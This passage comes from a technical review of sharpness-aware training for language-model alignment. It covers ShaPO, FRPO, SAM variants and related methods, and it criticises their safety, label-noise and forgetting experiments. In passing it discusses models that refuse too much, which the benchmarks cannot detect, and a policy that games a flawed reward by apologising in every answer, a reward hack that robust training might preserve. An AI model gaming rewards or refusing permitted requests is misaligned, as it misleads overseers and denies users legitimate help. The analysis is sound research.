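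A larger learning rate might have produced some of ShaPO's improvement over Dr.DPO. All the methods used the same rate, 0.0000005, and the ShaPO variants widened the reward margins on the training pairs fastest. Pythia-2.8B was also the least safe model under Dr.DPO, so it may just have needed more training. SAM makes the updates bigger by raising the weight $\sigma(-m)$. A stronger version of Dr.DPO might therefore match ShaPO, whereas the concern with logits-SAM was that a gentler version of ordinary DPO might match it.

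Like the refusal test for logits-SAM, these tests cannot detect a model that refuses too much, because all four benchmarks in the table's second figure contain only harmful requests. Yang and colleagues take the rising win rates as a sign that ShaPO does not make models overly cautious, but they define a higher win rate as a safer model, so refusals may raise it too. They report no results on harmless requests, mathematics or general knowledge, so the claim that selective perturbation spares other abilities is untested. Such tests are practical in safety training, as Niu et al. (2026) showed in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, which used part of the same PKU-SafeRLHF data and checked mathematics, code and instruction following.

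### Selective against uniform perturbation

The paper's main claim depends on a comparison of four versions of DPO on Llama-3-8B. One perturbs nothing, one perturbs randomly chosen neurons, one perturbs all parameters, and one perturbs only the neurons chosen by the probe. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Perturbation | PKU-SafeRLHF, MD-Judge | PKU-SafeRLHF, NVIDIA | New domains, MD-Judge | New domains, NVIDIA |
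|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 26.57 | 14.41 | 28.78 | 16.91 |
| Random neurons | 26.89 | 14.34 | 28.56 | 16.87 |
| All parameters | 25.56 | 13.03 | 26.83 | 15.12 |
| Selected neurons | 27.32 | 13.91 | 26.31 | 14.12 |

In new domains, selective perturbation beat uniform perturbation by 0.5 and 1.0 points. Uniform perturbation achieved 79% of the selective version's improvement over DPO as measured by MD-Judge, and 64% as measured by the NVIDIA classifier. It improved all four figures compared with ordinary DPO, so Yang and colleagues' claim that it degrades robustness under a change of domain holds only relative to the selective version.

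On PKU-SafeRLHF itself, uniform perturbation did better than selective. The rates correspond to whole numbers out of 798 prompts, so MD-Judge found 204 unsafe answers with uniform perturbation, 218 with selective and 212 with ordinary DPO. Differences of this size are within chance. The new domains probably contain around 30,000 prompts in total, so the choice of prompts matters less there, but a second training run could easily change a rate by a point. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. (The random row is the only one that does not fit whole numbers on PKU-SafeRLHF, so it may be an average over several random selections.)

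The random selection is a useful control, and its failure shows that perturbing an arbitrary small set of neurons does not help. But a perturbation of length $\rho$ is weak if it moves along neurons that hardly affect the loss, so the result may mean only that the perturbation has to raise the loss appreciably. Choosing the neurons with the largest gradients, without a probe, would test whether selecting them for their connection to safety adds anything.

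Yang and colleagues also do not give their value of the radius $\rho$, or say whether they tuned it separately for uniform perturbation. Logits-SAM was sensitive to the radius, so a half-point difference could disappear if each version used its own best value.

### Flipped labels as a test

To test robustness to wrong labels, Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in 10%, 20% or 40% of the training pairs, then evaluated the models on clean data. The win rate of ordinary DPO fell markedly as the noise increased, and those of the other data-centred losses also fell at high noise. ShaPO-T had a higher win rate than all of these methods at every noise rate, and ShaPO-R had the highest overall.

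ShaPO-R's result in the noise experiment is not evidence about flatness, because swapping the two answers does not change its loss. The target $t$ becomes $1-t$, the model's preference $q$ becomes $1-q$, and the two terms of $\mathcal{L}_R$ swap. As the loss is written, flipping every label in the dataset would not affect training. The preference information comes from the reward model, which its developers had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the original labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this separate signal explains the advantage. A fair test of the perturbation would compare ShaPO-R with the same reward-based loss at $\rho=0$, but the experiment does not include that run.

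ShaPO-T does learn from the flipped labels, so its result is more relevant. Its probe uses separate safety labels, which the flips apparently left intact, but these only determine which neurons to perturb. Random flips are a reasonable test of overfitting because nothing in the text predicts them. With 40% of labels flipped, a model that learned only the general pattern would settle at a reward margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4. To fit the flipped pairs too, it would have to memorise them individually.

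A lower win rate under noise can also mean that the model has learned too little. At a margin of zero, a flip rate of $\epsilon$ multiplies the average DPO gradient by $1-2\epsilon$, because flipped pairs contribute gradients in the opposite direction. At 40% noise, only a fifth of the gradient remains. After the same number of steps, a DPO-trained model could be worse because it has moved less, and a method that widens margins faster would then look robust without having prevented any memorisation. Comparing the training loss on flipped and correct pairs would distinguish undertraining from memorisation.

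Theory also suggests that preference training can tolerate much random noise without sharpness-aware methods. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps, assuming that prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferred answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until the share of flipped preference labels in the training data approaches 50%. The gap between this threshold and 50% shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ for $N$ training examples. When the clusters overlap, training needs far more data to tolerate the same noise.

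The evidence that SAM helps with wrong labels comes mainly from image classification, where Foret and colleagues saw large gains with 40% of labels replaced. According to *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), SAM with one perturbation for the whole batch does not beat ordinary training in practice in this setting unless batches are small, so some versions compute a separate perturbation for each example. ShaPO computes one perturbation per batch, and its noise experiment used batches of 128 for both models.

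Real labelling errors are also less random than these flips. Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data are wrong. They also consider a second kind of noise, in which judges err more often on close pairs. A judge may also err consistently, for example by preferring longer answers. A model can learn a consistent error as easily as a true preference and will repeat it on new prompts. Random flips do not reproduce these consistent errors, which lead to over-optimisation.

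ShaPO's experiments are mainly evidence about robustness to the training data, with overfitting as one possible explanation. ShaPO-T has no separate reward model to exploit. ShaPO-R has one, but it scores only the fixed pairs, never the trained model's own answers, so training cannot search for answers that the reward model overrates. Yang and colleagues report neither the KL divergence from the reference model nor the probability of the preferred answers.

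## Flatness over nearby policies: keeping alignment through later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after preference training, for instance on mathematics problems, and the model then loses some of what preference training taught it. Refusals are especially fragile, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *LoX* (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B for safety with DPO and then fine-tuned it further. Afterwards, the model gave unsafe answers to 33% of harmful requests if the safety training had used 22,500 preference examples, and to 15% if it had used 65,600.

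This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, happens after preference training, so it is separate from overfitting, over-optimisation, drift and likelihood displacement. Most remedies change the later fine-tuning, by mixing in old data or limiting how far the parameters can move, so they can help only if whoever runs that stage uses them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, ask instead whether the original training can make a model less likely to forget. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), preserved more safety and much more mathematical ability than ordinary GRPO, with almost no loss of first-stage reward. But later fine-tuning changed the models far more than FRPO's theory allows for.

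### From nearby parameters to nearby policies

A policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. SAM looks for parameters at which the loss stays low under every small change to the parameters. FRPO looks for a policy $\pi$ whose expected reward $R$ stays high under every policy $Q$ within a KL divergence $\rho$ of it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[R(y)] \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

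Here $Q$ is the model after the later fine-tuning, the limit $\rho$ applies to the average over prompts, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. Distance between policies depends only on how the models answer, so unlike distance between parameters, it stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the model's answers.

Nobody could search through every $Q$, but the inner minimum has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and replace the limit on KL with a price $\lambda$ per nat. Define

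$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-R(y)/\lambda}\big], \qquad Q^*(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{-R(y)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

Writing out $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi) = \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \lambda\log Z.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is smallest when $Q = Q^*$, where it equals $-\lambda\log Z$. The worst-case policy $Q^*$ is the RLHF optimum with the sign reversed: it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with reward. For every $Q$ within the KL limit, it follows that

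$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R] \;\ge\; -\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-R(y)/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\rho.$$

This holds for any $\lambda$, and the best choice of $\lambda$ makes it exact. Sabbaghi and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune, which makes the term $\lambda\rho$ a constant. FRPO therefore replaces the expected reward in the RLHF objective with the entropic risk, $-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-R/\lambda}]$, averaged over prompts. For large $\lambda$, the entropic risk is roughly the mean reward minus the reward variance divided by $2\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the objective becomes that of ordinary GRPO.

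Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and a policy earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%. Its mean reward is 0.90, but its robust value is

$$-0.5\,\log\big(0.9\,e^{-2} + 0.1\big) \approx 0.75.$$

A policy that always earns 0.85 has a robust value of 0.85, so FRPO ranks it above the first policy despite its lower mean. $Q^*$ raises the first policy's failure rate from 10% to 45%, a shift of 0.41 nats, which lowers its mean reward to 0.55, but reweighting the constant policy's answers cannot lower its reward.

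However, for a fixed $\lambda$, the radius of protection shrinks as the model improves. If training cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%, the worst-case policy for $\lambda = 0.5$ is then only 0.08 nats away. Lowering $\lambda$ as the model improves can counteract this.

### How the update differs from GRPO

GRPO weights each answer in a group by its advantage $A_i$. Leaving aside some corrections, FRPO uses the weight

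$$a_i = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{-A_j/\lambda}}\right),$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. It needs neither a second gradient nor extra answers, so it costs no more than GRPO.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and, in a group of eight answers, seven earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0. GRPO gives each success a weight of 0.125 and the failure −0.875. FRPO gives them 0.222 and −1.554, both about 1.8 times GRPO's weights. If only one of the eight answers succeeds, FRPO's weights are about half of GRPO's. When every reward is 0 or 1, FRPO therefore amounts to GRPO with more emphasis on prompts that the model already usually answers well.

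The "1" in the formula comes from a baseline term, without which every sampled answer would have a negative weight. When Sabbaghi and colleagues left this term out, the model collapsed into gibberish. They also correct the bias that arises from estimating the logarithm of an average from a few answers, by recomputing the estimate with each answer left out in turn. Omitting this correction made no visible difference during the original training, but the model became more harmful during later fine-tuning, so ordinary training curves may not show a loss of robustness.

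### Safety after further fine-tuning

For the safety experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct, which has few built-in safeguards, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 1,000 harmful prompts, scored for safety, and 1,000 harmless ones, scored for helpfulness. A model that refused everything would therefore do badly, but not in the refusal tests of logits-SAM and ShaPO. FRPO ended with a negligibly lower safety reward than GRPO. Its reward on harmless prompts was higher, probably because it gives heavy weight to an occasional needless refusal when the other answers in the group are helpful.

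They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca (ordinary instructions), on GSM8K mathematics solutions, and by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts with a helpfulness reward. After each fine-tuning, they measured how often the models refused harmful requests from HarmBench and how harmful their answers were on StrongREJECT, averaging over three runs.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, FRPO with $\lambda = 0.2$ kept more of both models' safety than GRPO. It also had the highest HarmBench refusal rates in a wider comparison, which included Llama models trained to withstand simulated attacks or to produce incoherent output on harmful prompts. On StrongREJECT it only matched the best of these. The wider comparison is less controlled because the Llama models began from different base models and safety data. GRPO had the higher safety reward while the models were still close to their starting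 point, as expected for a method that maximises the mean, and fell behind only as KL grew.

Sabbaghi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by looking at the safety reward after Alpaca, so the GSM8K test, which reused the same value, is fairer. FRPO again preserved more safety, by a larger margin for Mistral. Mistral's GSM8K score rose from 48.7% to 56.2% with FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% with GRPO, so FRPO did not preserve safety by making the model learn less. Scores on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 31.1% with FRPO and 32.3% with GRPO to 24.4% for both. Coding was not part of the reward, and FRPO did not noticeably protect it.

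The UltraFeedback results are less favourable to FRPO. Safety declined under every setting as answers grew longer and harmful ones became more detailed. A smaller $\lambda$ preserved more safety but gave less helpful answers. GRPO and FRPO lay at different points on the same trade-off curve, and no FRPO setting was better than GRPO on both safety and helpfulness.

### Mathematics after training on code

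The clearest numbers come from a test with no safety content. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with a reward for correct final answers, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. Scores on MATH500 (mathematics) and MBPP+ (coding) are percentages.

| First-stage training | MATH500 before code training | MATH500 after | MBPP+ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
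| FRPO, $\lambda = 10$ | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 4$ | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

With $\lambda = 2$ the model lost 8.5 points, compared with 30.7 for GRPO, and its coding improved about as much. Picking the best $\lambda$ afterwards can't explain this, since six of the seven settings beat GRPO by at least 11 points. Each average covers three runs of the code training, apparently all starting from a single mathematics-trained model per setting. The dip at $\lambda = 0.5$ suggests that differences between those starting models can shift the result by several points.

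The effect is surprisingly large for such a mild change to GRPO. With $\lambda = 2$ and a reward of 0 or 1, problems the model almost always solves get at most 1.65 times the weight of those it almost never solves. The GRPO model also ended well below the 56.6% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored before any of this training, so the code examples did more than undo GRPO's gains. Some of the loss may come from answer format, if the models stopped giving a final answer that the checking program could find. Counting how often each model still gave one would show whether this happened.

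### Does later fine-tuning stay inside the ball?

The guarantee applies only if the fine-tuned model remains within $\rho$ of the original. Sabbaghi and colleagues tracked KL during later fine-tuning and found that it grew steadily but stayed within about 0.3 nats per token. The theorem measures KL per answer, so for a 100-token answer this comes to 30 nats, enough to make an answer certain when its original probability was one in ten trillion. A worst-case guarantee over a ball that large is vacuous for a language model, because the model gives almost every answer some tiny probability.

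The values of $\lambda$ that worked best imply a much smaller ball. In the large-$\lambda$ approximation, the best $\lambda$ for a given radius is $s/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward. In the safety experiments $s$ was about 0.05 and the best $\lambda$ was 0.2, while in mathematics $s$ was about 0.5 and the best $\lambda$ was 2. Both are ten times larger in mathematics, as the theory predicts for a fixed radius, although the grid of $\lambda$ values was coarse. But both pairs imply a radius of about 0.03 nats per answer, roughly a thousandth of the 30 nats above. The theorem therefore does not explain FRPO's experimental success after ordinary fine-tuning. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning does far less harm per nat than the worst case because it does not specifically favour low-reward answers.

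The later fine-tuning was also fairly gentle. For code, the researchers trained small added matrices (LoRA) because updating all the parameters had badly damaged mathematics scores in early trials. On Alpaca, a higher learning rate harmed both general ability and safety. *RL's Razor* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning can move a model arbitrarily far from its starting point.

Evidence is mixed on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* found that KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts forgetting, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relation. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and in some comparisons a larger KL did not mean more forgetting. FRPO's ball is also defined by KL on the original training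 prompts rather than on the new task, and a model can change a great deal on coding prompts while its answers to harmful requests barely change.

### Drift and faulty rewards

The ball in FRPO surrounds the trained policy, so it does not limit drift from the reference model. Only the ordinary KL penalty does that, and it works against the robustness FRPO seeks. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that, within the range that left helpfulness and the variety of answers intact, a weaker penalty, and hence more drift, gave models that kept more of their safety reward through later fine-tuning. This complicates the comparison with GRPO, because they tuned $\beta$ to keep first-stage drift bounded, not equal. An FRPO model that drifted further than its GRPO counterpart would have gained some robustness from the extra drift alone.

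FRPO also treats the reward as accurate. If the reward model overrates apologies, a policy that apologises in every answer earns a high, steady reward and so scores well under the robust objective. Ackermann and colleagues seek flatness to get an accurate reward, whereas Sabbaghi and colleagues seek it to preserve the reward through later changes, which could preserve a reward hack just as well. The FRPO experiments do not track a proxy reward against a gold one, so they are not evidence about over-optimisation.

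### The alternative in parameter space

Sabbaghi and colleagues do not list SAM among the baselines for the safety experiments, but a revised version of the paper adds a comparison with GRPO trained with SAM.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested SAM during pretraining. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about $\tfrac12|\Delta|^2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the move, so a flatter model should forget less. They continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B on 50 billion tokens, once with the standard optimiser and once with SAM, and then fine-tuned both versions to the same loss on each new task. SAM reduced the drop in benchmark scores by 31% after training on MetaMath, 22% on StackMathQA and 35% on the instruction data of Tülu-3, but did not reduce it on MusicPile,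 a music dataset. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower, 42.9 against 43.2.

Watts and colleagues also measured $\kappa$ directly in models of 60 million parameters. SAM lowered it, and they attribute the reduced forgetting to this flattening rather than to the weights moving less during fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues report no comparable measurement to separate the two. Higher learning rates in ordinary pretraining also lowered $\kappa$ and reduced forgetting, so SAM is not the only way to get the benefit. These models retained general ability from pretraining. Watts and colleagues leave open whether a flatter starting model would also retain more after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

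## Whether flatness itself explains the gains

Watts and colleagues could link reduced forgetting to flatness because they measured the curvature along the path that later fine-tuning took. Most work on preference fine-tuning offers weaker evidence. It shows that training with a sharpness-aware method led to better answers, and sometimes that the final model was also flatter, but something else the method does could have improved the answers. Research on other networks gives general reasons to doubt that flatness explains the gains, and existing experiments leave open at least three rival explanations.

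### Rescaling changes sharpness without changing the model

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that many networks can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing their outputs. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit has output $v\max(0, ux)$ and is trained to output 1 when $x = 1$, with loss $(uv-1)^2/2$. Every positive pair with $uv = 1$ fits perfectly and computes the same function, so all these networks generalise equally well. But their sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$. Flatness measured this way therefore cannot by itself explain good generalisation.

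The usual reply is to measure perturbations relative to the size of each parameter. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to SAM. In the example, the condition becomes $(\delta_u/u)^2 + (\delta_v/v)^2 \le \rho^2$, and the worst-case rise in loss is about $\rho^2$ at both points. Without the correction, it would be $\rho^2$ at the first point and $50\rho^2$ at the second.

Language models can be rescaled in the same way. In logits-SAM, doubling the scaling that the model applies to its final hidden states and halving the output matrix $W$ would leave the logits unchanged, but a perturbation of $W$ with the same radius $\rho$ would then change them twice as much. The same radius can therefore have different effects in different models, which may be one reason why Luo and colleagues needed different radii for Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B.

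The objection is less damaging when two training runs start from the same model, because nobody rescales the weights on purpose. But SAM itself might rescale them somewhat. Moving from $(10, 0.1)$ to $(1, 1)$ cuts the curvature by a factor of 50 without changing the model's output. In Luo and colleagues' results, such rebalancing could explain part of the 11% fall in the trace over all parameters, but none of the 5% fall in the trace over the logits.

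### Flat solutions that fail and sharp ones that work

Adaptive measures remove the rescaling problem, but they don't predict generalisation well either. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested several of them in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, using image classifiers trained from scratch, CLIP image-and-text models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper models made fewer errors on data unlike the training data.

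When methods use different learning rates, as they did in part of Ackermann and colleagues' work on gradient regularisation (GR), a difference in sharpness between the resulting models may come from the learning rate and have no bearing on quality. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared finished models, so their results count against sharpness as a predictor of quality but leave open whether SAM improves a given model.

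Wen, Li and Ma (2023) examined what SAM does in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They used two-layer networks and a simple task in which the inputs are strings of $+1$ and $-1$ and the label is the product of the first two entries. The result depended on small details of the network:

- In a plain network, every flattest solution generalises.
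- When the network has bias terms, some of the flattest solutions merely memorise the training data, and SAM fails to generalise.
- With a simplified form of layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions again memorise the data, yet SAM still finds solutions that generalise.

In the last case, flatness can't be the whole reason for SAM's success, because equally flat solutions fail. Transformers are more complicated than these networks, so nobody knows which case they resemble. A direct test would compare models that reach the same flatness by different methods, such as SAM, a higher learning rate and averaging the weights of successive checkpoints. If flatness is the cause, the benefit should be similar for each method.

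### A weaker push on rejected answers

The rival explanations are easier to compare once the DPO gradient is split into its factors. For one pair it is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t\in y_w} J_t^{\top} g_t - \sum_{t\in y_l} J_t^{\top} g_t\right],$$

where $m$ is the reward margin, $g_t$ is the residual at token $t$ and $J_t$ describes how the logits there respond to the parameters. SAM evaluates the weight, the residuals and the Jacobians $J_t$ at the perturbed point. An experimenter could instead perturb one factor at a time and take the others from the original point, as Functional-SAM does with the Jacobian in pretraining.

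The perturbed residuals weaken the push on rejected answers relative to the pull on preferred ones. As the step-size example showed, a smaller step can produce much of the same damping. The AdamW optimiser largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, but not changes in the balance between pull and push.

A simple control is ordinary DPO with separate weights on the two halves of the gradient, the pull toward the preferred response and the push away from the rejected one, tuned as carefully as $\rho$. A stricter control would compute the SAM gradient at each step, measure the lengths of its two halves, and rescale the halves of the ordinary gradient to match. This would keep SAM's balance between pull and push but discard its information about individual directions of curvature. If the model did worse than with SAM, the case that curvature explains the gains would be stronger.

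### Reweighting the examples

SAM also changes how much weight each example gets. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan studied this in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, starting with logistic regression. Suppose SAM perturbs the model separately for each example and lowers every margin by 1. For an example the model already fits, with margin 2, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ rises from 0.12 to 0.27. For one it gets wrong, with margin $-2$, the weight rises from 0.88 to 0.95. The second example's weight therefore drops from 7.4 times the first's to 3.5 times. Since models tend to fit correctly labelled examples first, this shifts influence away from wrong labels.

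Baek and colleagues then tested whether the reweighting matters in deep image classifiers. It occurred there too, but modifying SAM to remove it did not visibly reduce accuracy. They concluded that SAM's robustness came from its effect on the Jacobian. In a simplified two-layer network, this effect penalises large last-layer weights and hidden activations. Adding such penalties directly recovered most of SAM's benefit in deep networks. They also point out that accuracy under label noise peaks long before the loss converges, so the flatness of the final minimum is an unlikely explanation.

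Reweighting may matter more in DPO. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ has the same form as in logistic regression, and the reweighting in Dr.DPO accounted for most of the gap between plain DPO and ShaPO. Running SAM with the weights $\sigma(-m)$ taken from the unperturbed model would control for reweighting. Running ordinary DPO with each pair's weight taken from the perturbed model would show the effect of reweighting alone.

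### Extra tuning

Having an extra setting to tune gives a method more chances to produce a good result. To remove this advantage, every method should get the same number of training runs, with settings chosen on one set of prompts, results measured on another, and the final runs repeated with new random seeds. A placebo would also help, using a perturbation of the same length as sharpness-aware training's but in a random direction. This adds the same setting to tune without targeting the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

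The placebo would be most useful for logits-SAM, because its perturbation is so small. Ignoring the model's learned scaling, the best radius for Pythia-2.8B moves the logits at any position by at most about 0.005. For a pair with 200 tokens, residuals with an average length of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin would fall by only 0.05 even if the perturbation lowered it as much as possible at every token. The pair's weight would then rise by 2.5 to 5%.

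It is hard to see how such a small change in the gradient could raise a win rate by four points, unless the learned scaling makes the changes in the logits much larger or small changes accumulate over thousands of steps. If neither happens, tuning and chance become more plausible explanations. Luo and colleagues could narrow down the possibilities by reporting the angle between the ordinary and the perturbed gradient during training.

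### Which layers to perturb

The evidence conflicts on where the perturbation should go. Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer and report gains throughout. Ackermann and colleagues leave that layer and the embedding layer alone, which they say makes training more stable. In their comparison at $\gamma = 0.001$, the model scored 58.4% when they perturbed only the transformer blocks and 49.1% when they perturbed all the parameters. Baek and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also favour the part of SAM that does not act through the logits, whereas logits-SAM acts almost entirely through them. (It does change the gradients that reach the lower layers through $W$, but a move of 0.0001 barely alters $W$.)

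The difference in loss can explain why the findings of Luo and colleagues differ from those of Baek and Singh. Image classification and pretraining involve no rejected answers, so they cannot benefit from the softer push against such answers that the logit path provides in DPO.

GRPO also lowers the probability of some answers, so the conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' results needs a different explanation. Squeezing should be weaker in GRPO because it trains on answers the model has just generated. Ackermann and colleagues state that likelihood displacement does not occur at all in such methods. If they are right, perturbing the output layer would correct little in GRPO. That would explain a lack of improvement, but they found a loss of nine points.

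Several features of their comparison could account for the loss:

- It rests on a single seed. In their GSM8K experiments, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.3 to 3.8 points, so a gap of nine points is probably more than chance but not certainly.
- The penalty adds up over parameters, so the same $\gamma$ regularises more strongly when it covers more of them. A smaller $\gamma$ might have suited the full perturbation better.
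- The small Qwen 2.5 models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the output. In the 0.5B model, it holds 136 million of the 494 million parameters. Perturbing it changes the model's input as well as its logits, which logits-SAM never does.
- The algorithm shortens the combined gradient to length 1. A large correction in that matrix would therefore shrink the update everywhere else.

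ShaPO provides some further evidence that the loss matters. With plain DPO, Yang and colleagues improved safety by perturbing all the parameters, and did about as well by perturbing neurons inside the transformer blocks, so including the output layer did no obvious harm. Settling this would require training the same model with DPO and with GRPO, perturbing the output layer alone or the blocks alone in each case, and sizing each perturbation to raise the loss by the same amount. Using a model with separate input and output matrices would make it possible to tell their effects apart.

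### Flattening the reward for image generators

With image generators, developers can smooth the reward separately from the model's parameters. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise step by step, and developers can fine-tune them by following the gradient of a reward model that scores the result. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* combines two perturbations. One alters the finished image slightly in the direction that lowers its reward most, so that the generator learns from the lowest score among nearby images. The other alters the generator's parameters, as SAM does.

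An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separates the two. All runs trained on the reward model HPSv2, and the table gives scores from ImageReward, a different reward model that stands in for human preference. The four rows are existing methods, which differ in which denoising steps they send gradients through.

| Fine-tuning method | No perturbation | Image only | Parameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
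| DRaFT | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Perturbing the image alone produced most of the gain for AlignProp and DRaFT and about half of it for ReFL and DRTune. Smoothing the reward can therefore help without perturbing the parameters. This supports Ackermann and colleagues' premise that sharp peaks in the reward are harmful, but it also means that training can avoid them without flat parameters. The nearest equivalent for text might be to score each answer by the lowest reward among several paraphrases of it. If that worked as well as GR, the flatness of the language model's parameters would matter less than the smoothness of the reward.

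The results are weaker evidence about over-optimisation. The training reward also rose, from 25.1 to 32.0 for AlignProp when both perturbations were added. Without them, AlignProp had barely raised the reward above the original model's 23.6, so the perturbations may simply have made training more effective. The researchers also tried three sizes for each perturbation and compared them on a test set used in the main results, but left the baselines at their published settings.

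One paper tracked the sharpness of the reward during a single fine-tuning run and found that it correlated with lower scores from two other reward models ($-0.80$ and $-0.67$). But any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate negatively with one that falls, so this doesn't show that sharpness caused the lower scores. A study with 17 human judges favoured the new method, but the paper describes the study as too small for firm conclusions.

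Less drift from the original model does not seem to explain the gains. The researchers measured drift using FID, a standard distance between image distributions. The perturbations reduced FID from 76 to 49 for ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 for DRTune, and the scores improved in both cases.

### SAM with exact rewards

*Flat-RLVR* applies SAM where a program checks the answers, so no faulty reward model is involved. It trains small models on mathematics and measures Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@256, the share of problems that at least one of 256 attempts solves. Ordinary training tends to raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@256. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks and three seeds, first without the method and then with it. DAPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO.

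| Model | Algorithm | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 15.6 → 15.2 | 64.8 → 67.3 |
| | DAPO | 16.3 → 16.3 | 65.2 → 68.6 |
| | CISPO | 15.7 → 15.6 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 6.5 → 6.5 | 48.4 → 50.4 |
| | DAPO | 6.7 → 6.4 | 47.9 → 49.1 |
| | CISPO | 6.7 → 6.6 | 47.4 → 48.7 |

Pass@256 improved in all six comparisons with little loss in Pass@1. However, the gains come mostly from three competition sets of only 30 problems each, where solving one more problem adds 3.3 points. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the changes in Pass@256 ranged from −1.5 to +0.3 points and averaged slightly below zero.

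The model trained with the method was much flatter. The researchers measured one model of each kind, and random noise in the parameters raised the loss by 0.44 on average after ordinary GRPO and by 0.06 after GRPO with the method. They scaled the noise to the size of the parameters, which largely answers Dinh and colleagues' objection.

An ablation makes it harder to credit SAM's perturbation with the whole gain. The full method perturbs the parameters only at every tenth step, shrinks the radius as training proceeds and again when the model is solving few problems, and subtracts the mean from the gradients at the perturbed steps. It raised Pass@256 by 4.4 points over GRPO, whereas periodic SAM alone raised it by only 1.5 points and lowered Pass@1 from 15.2% to 9.8%. Shrinking the radius increased the Pass@256 gain and restored most of the lost Pass@1 accuracy, so a stronger push towards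 flatness was not better. The ablation did not test subtracting the mean gradient without SAM.

The method also departs from SAM in a way that could matter. To save memory, it does not store the uphill move. It returns by subtracting a move computed from the second gradient, so the parameters end up displaced from where they started by about

$$-\rho^2\,\frac{Hg}{|g|^2}.$$

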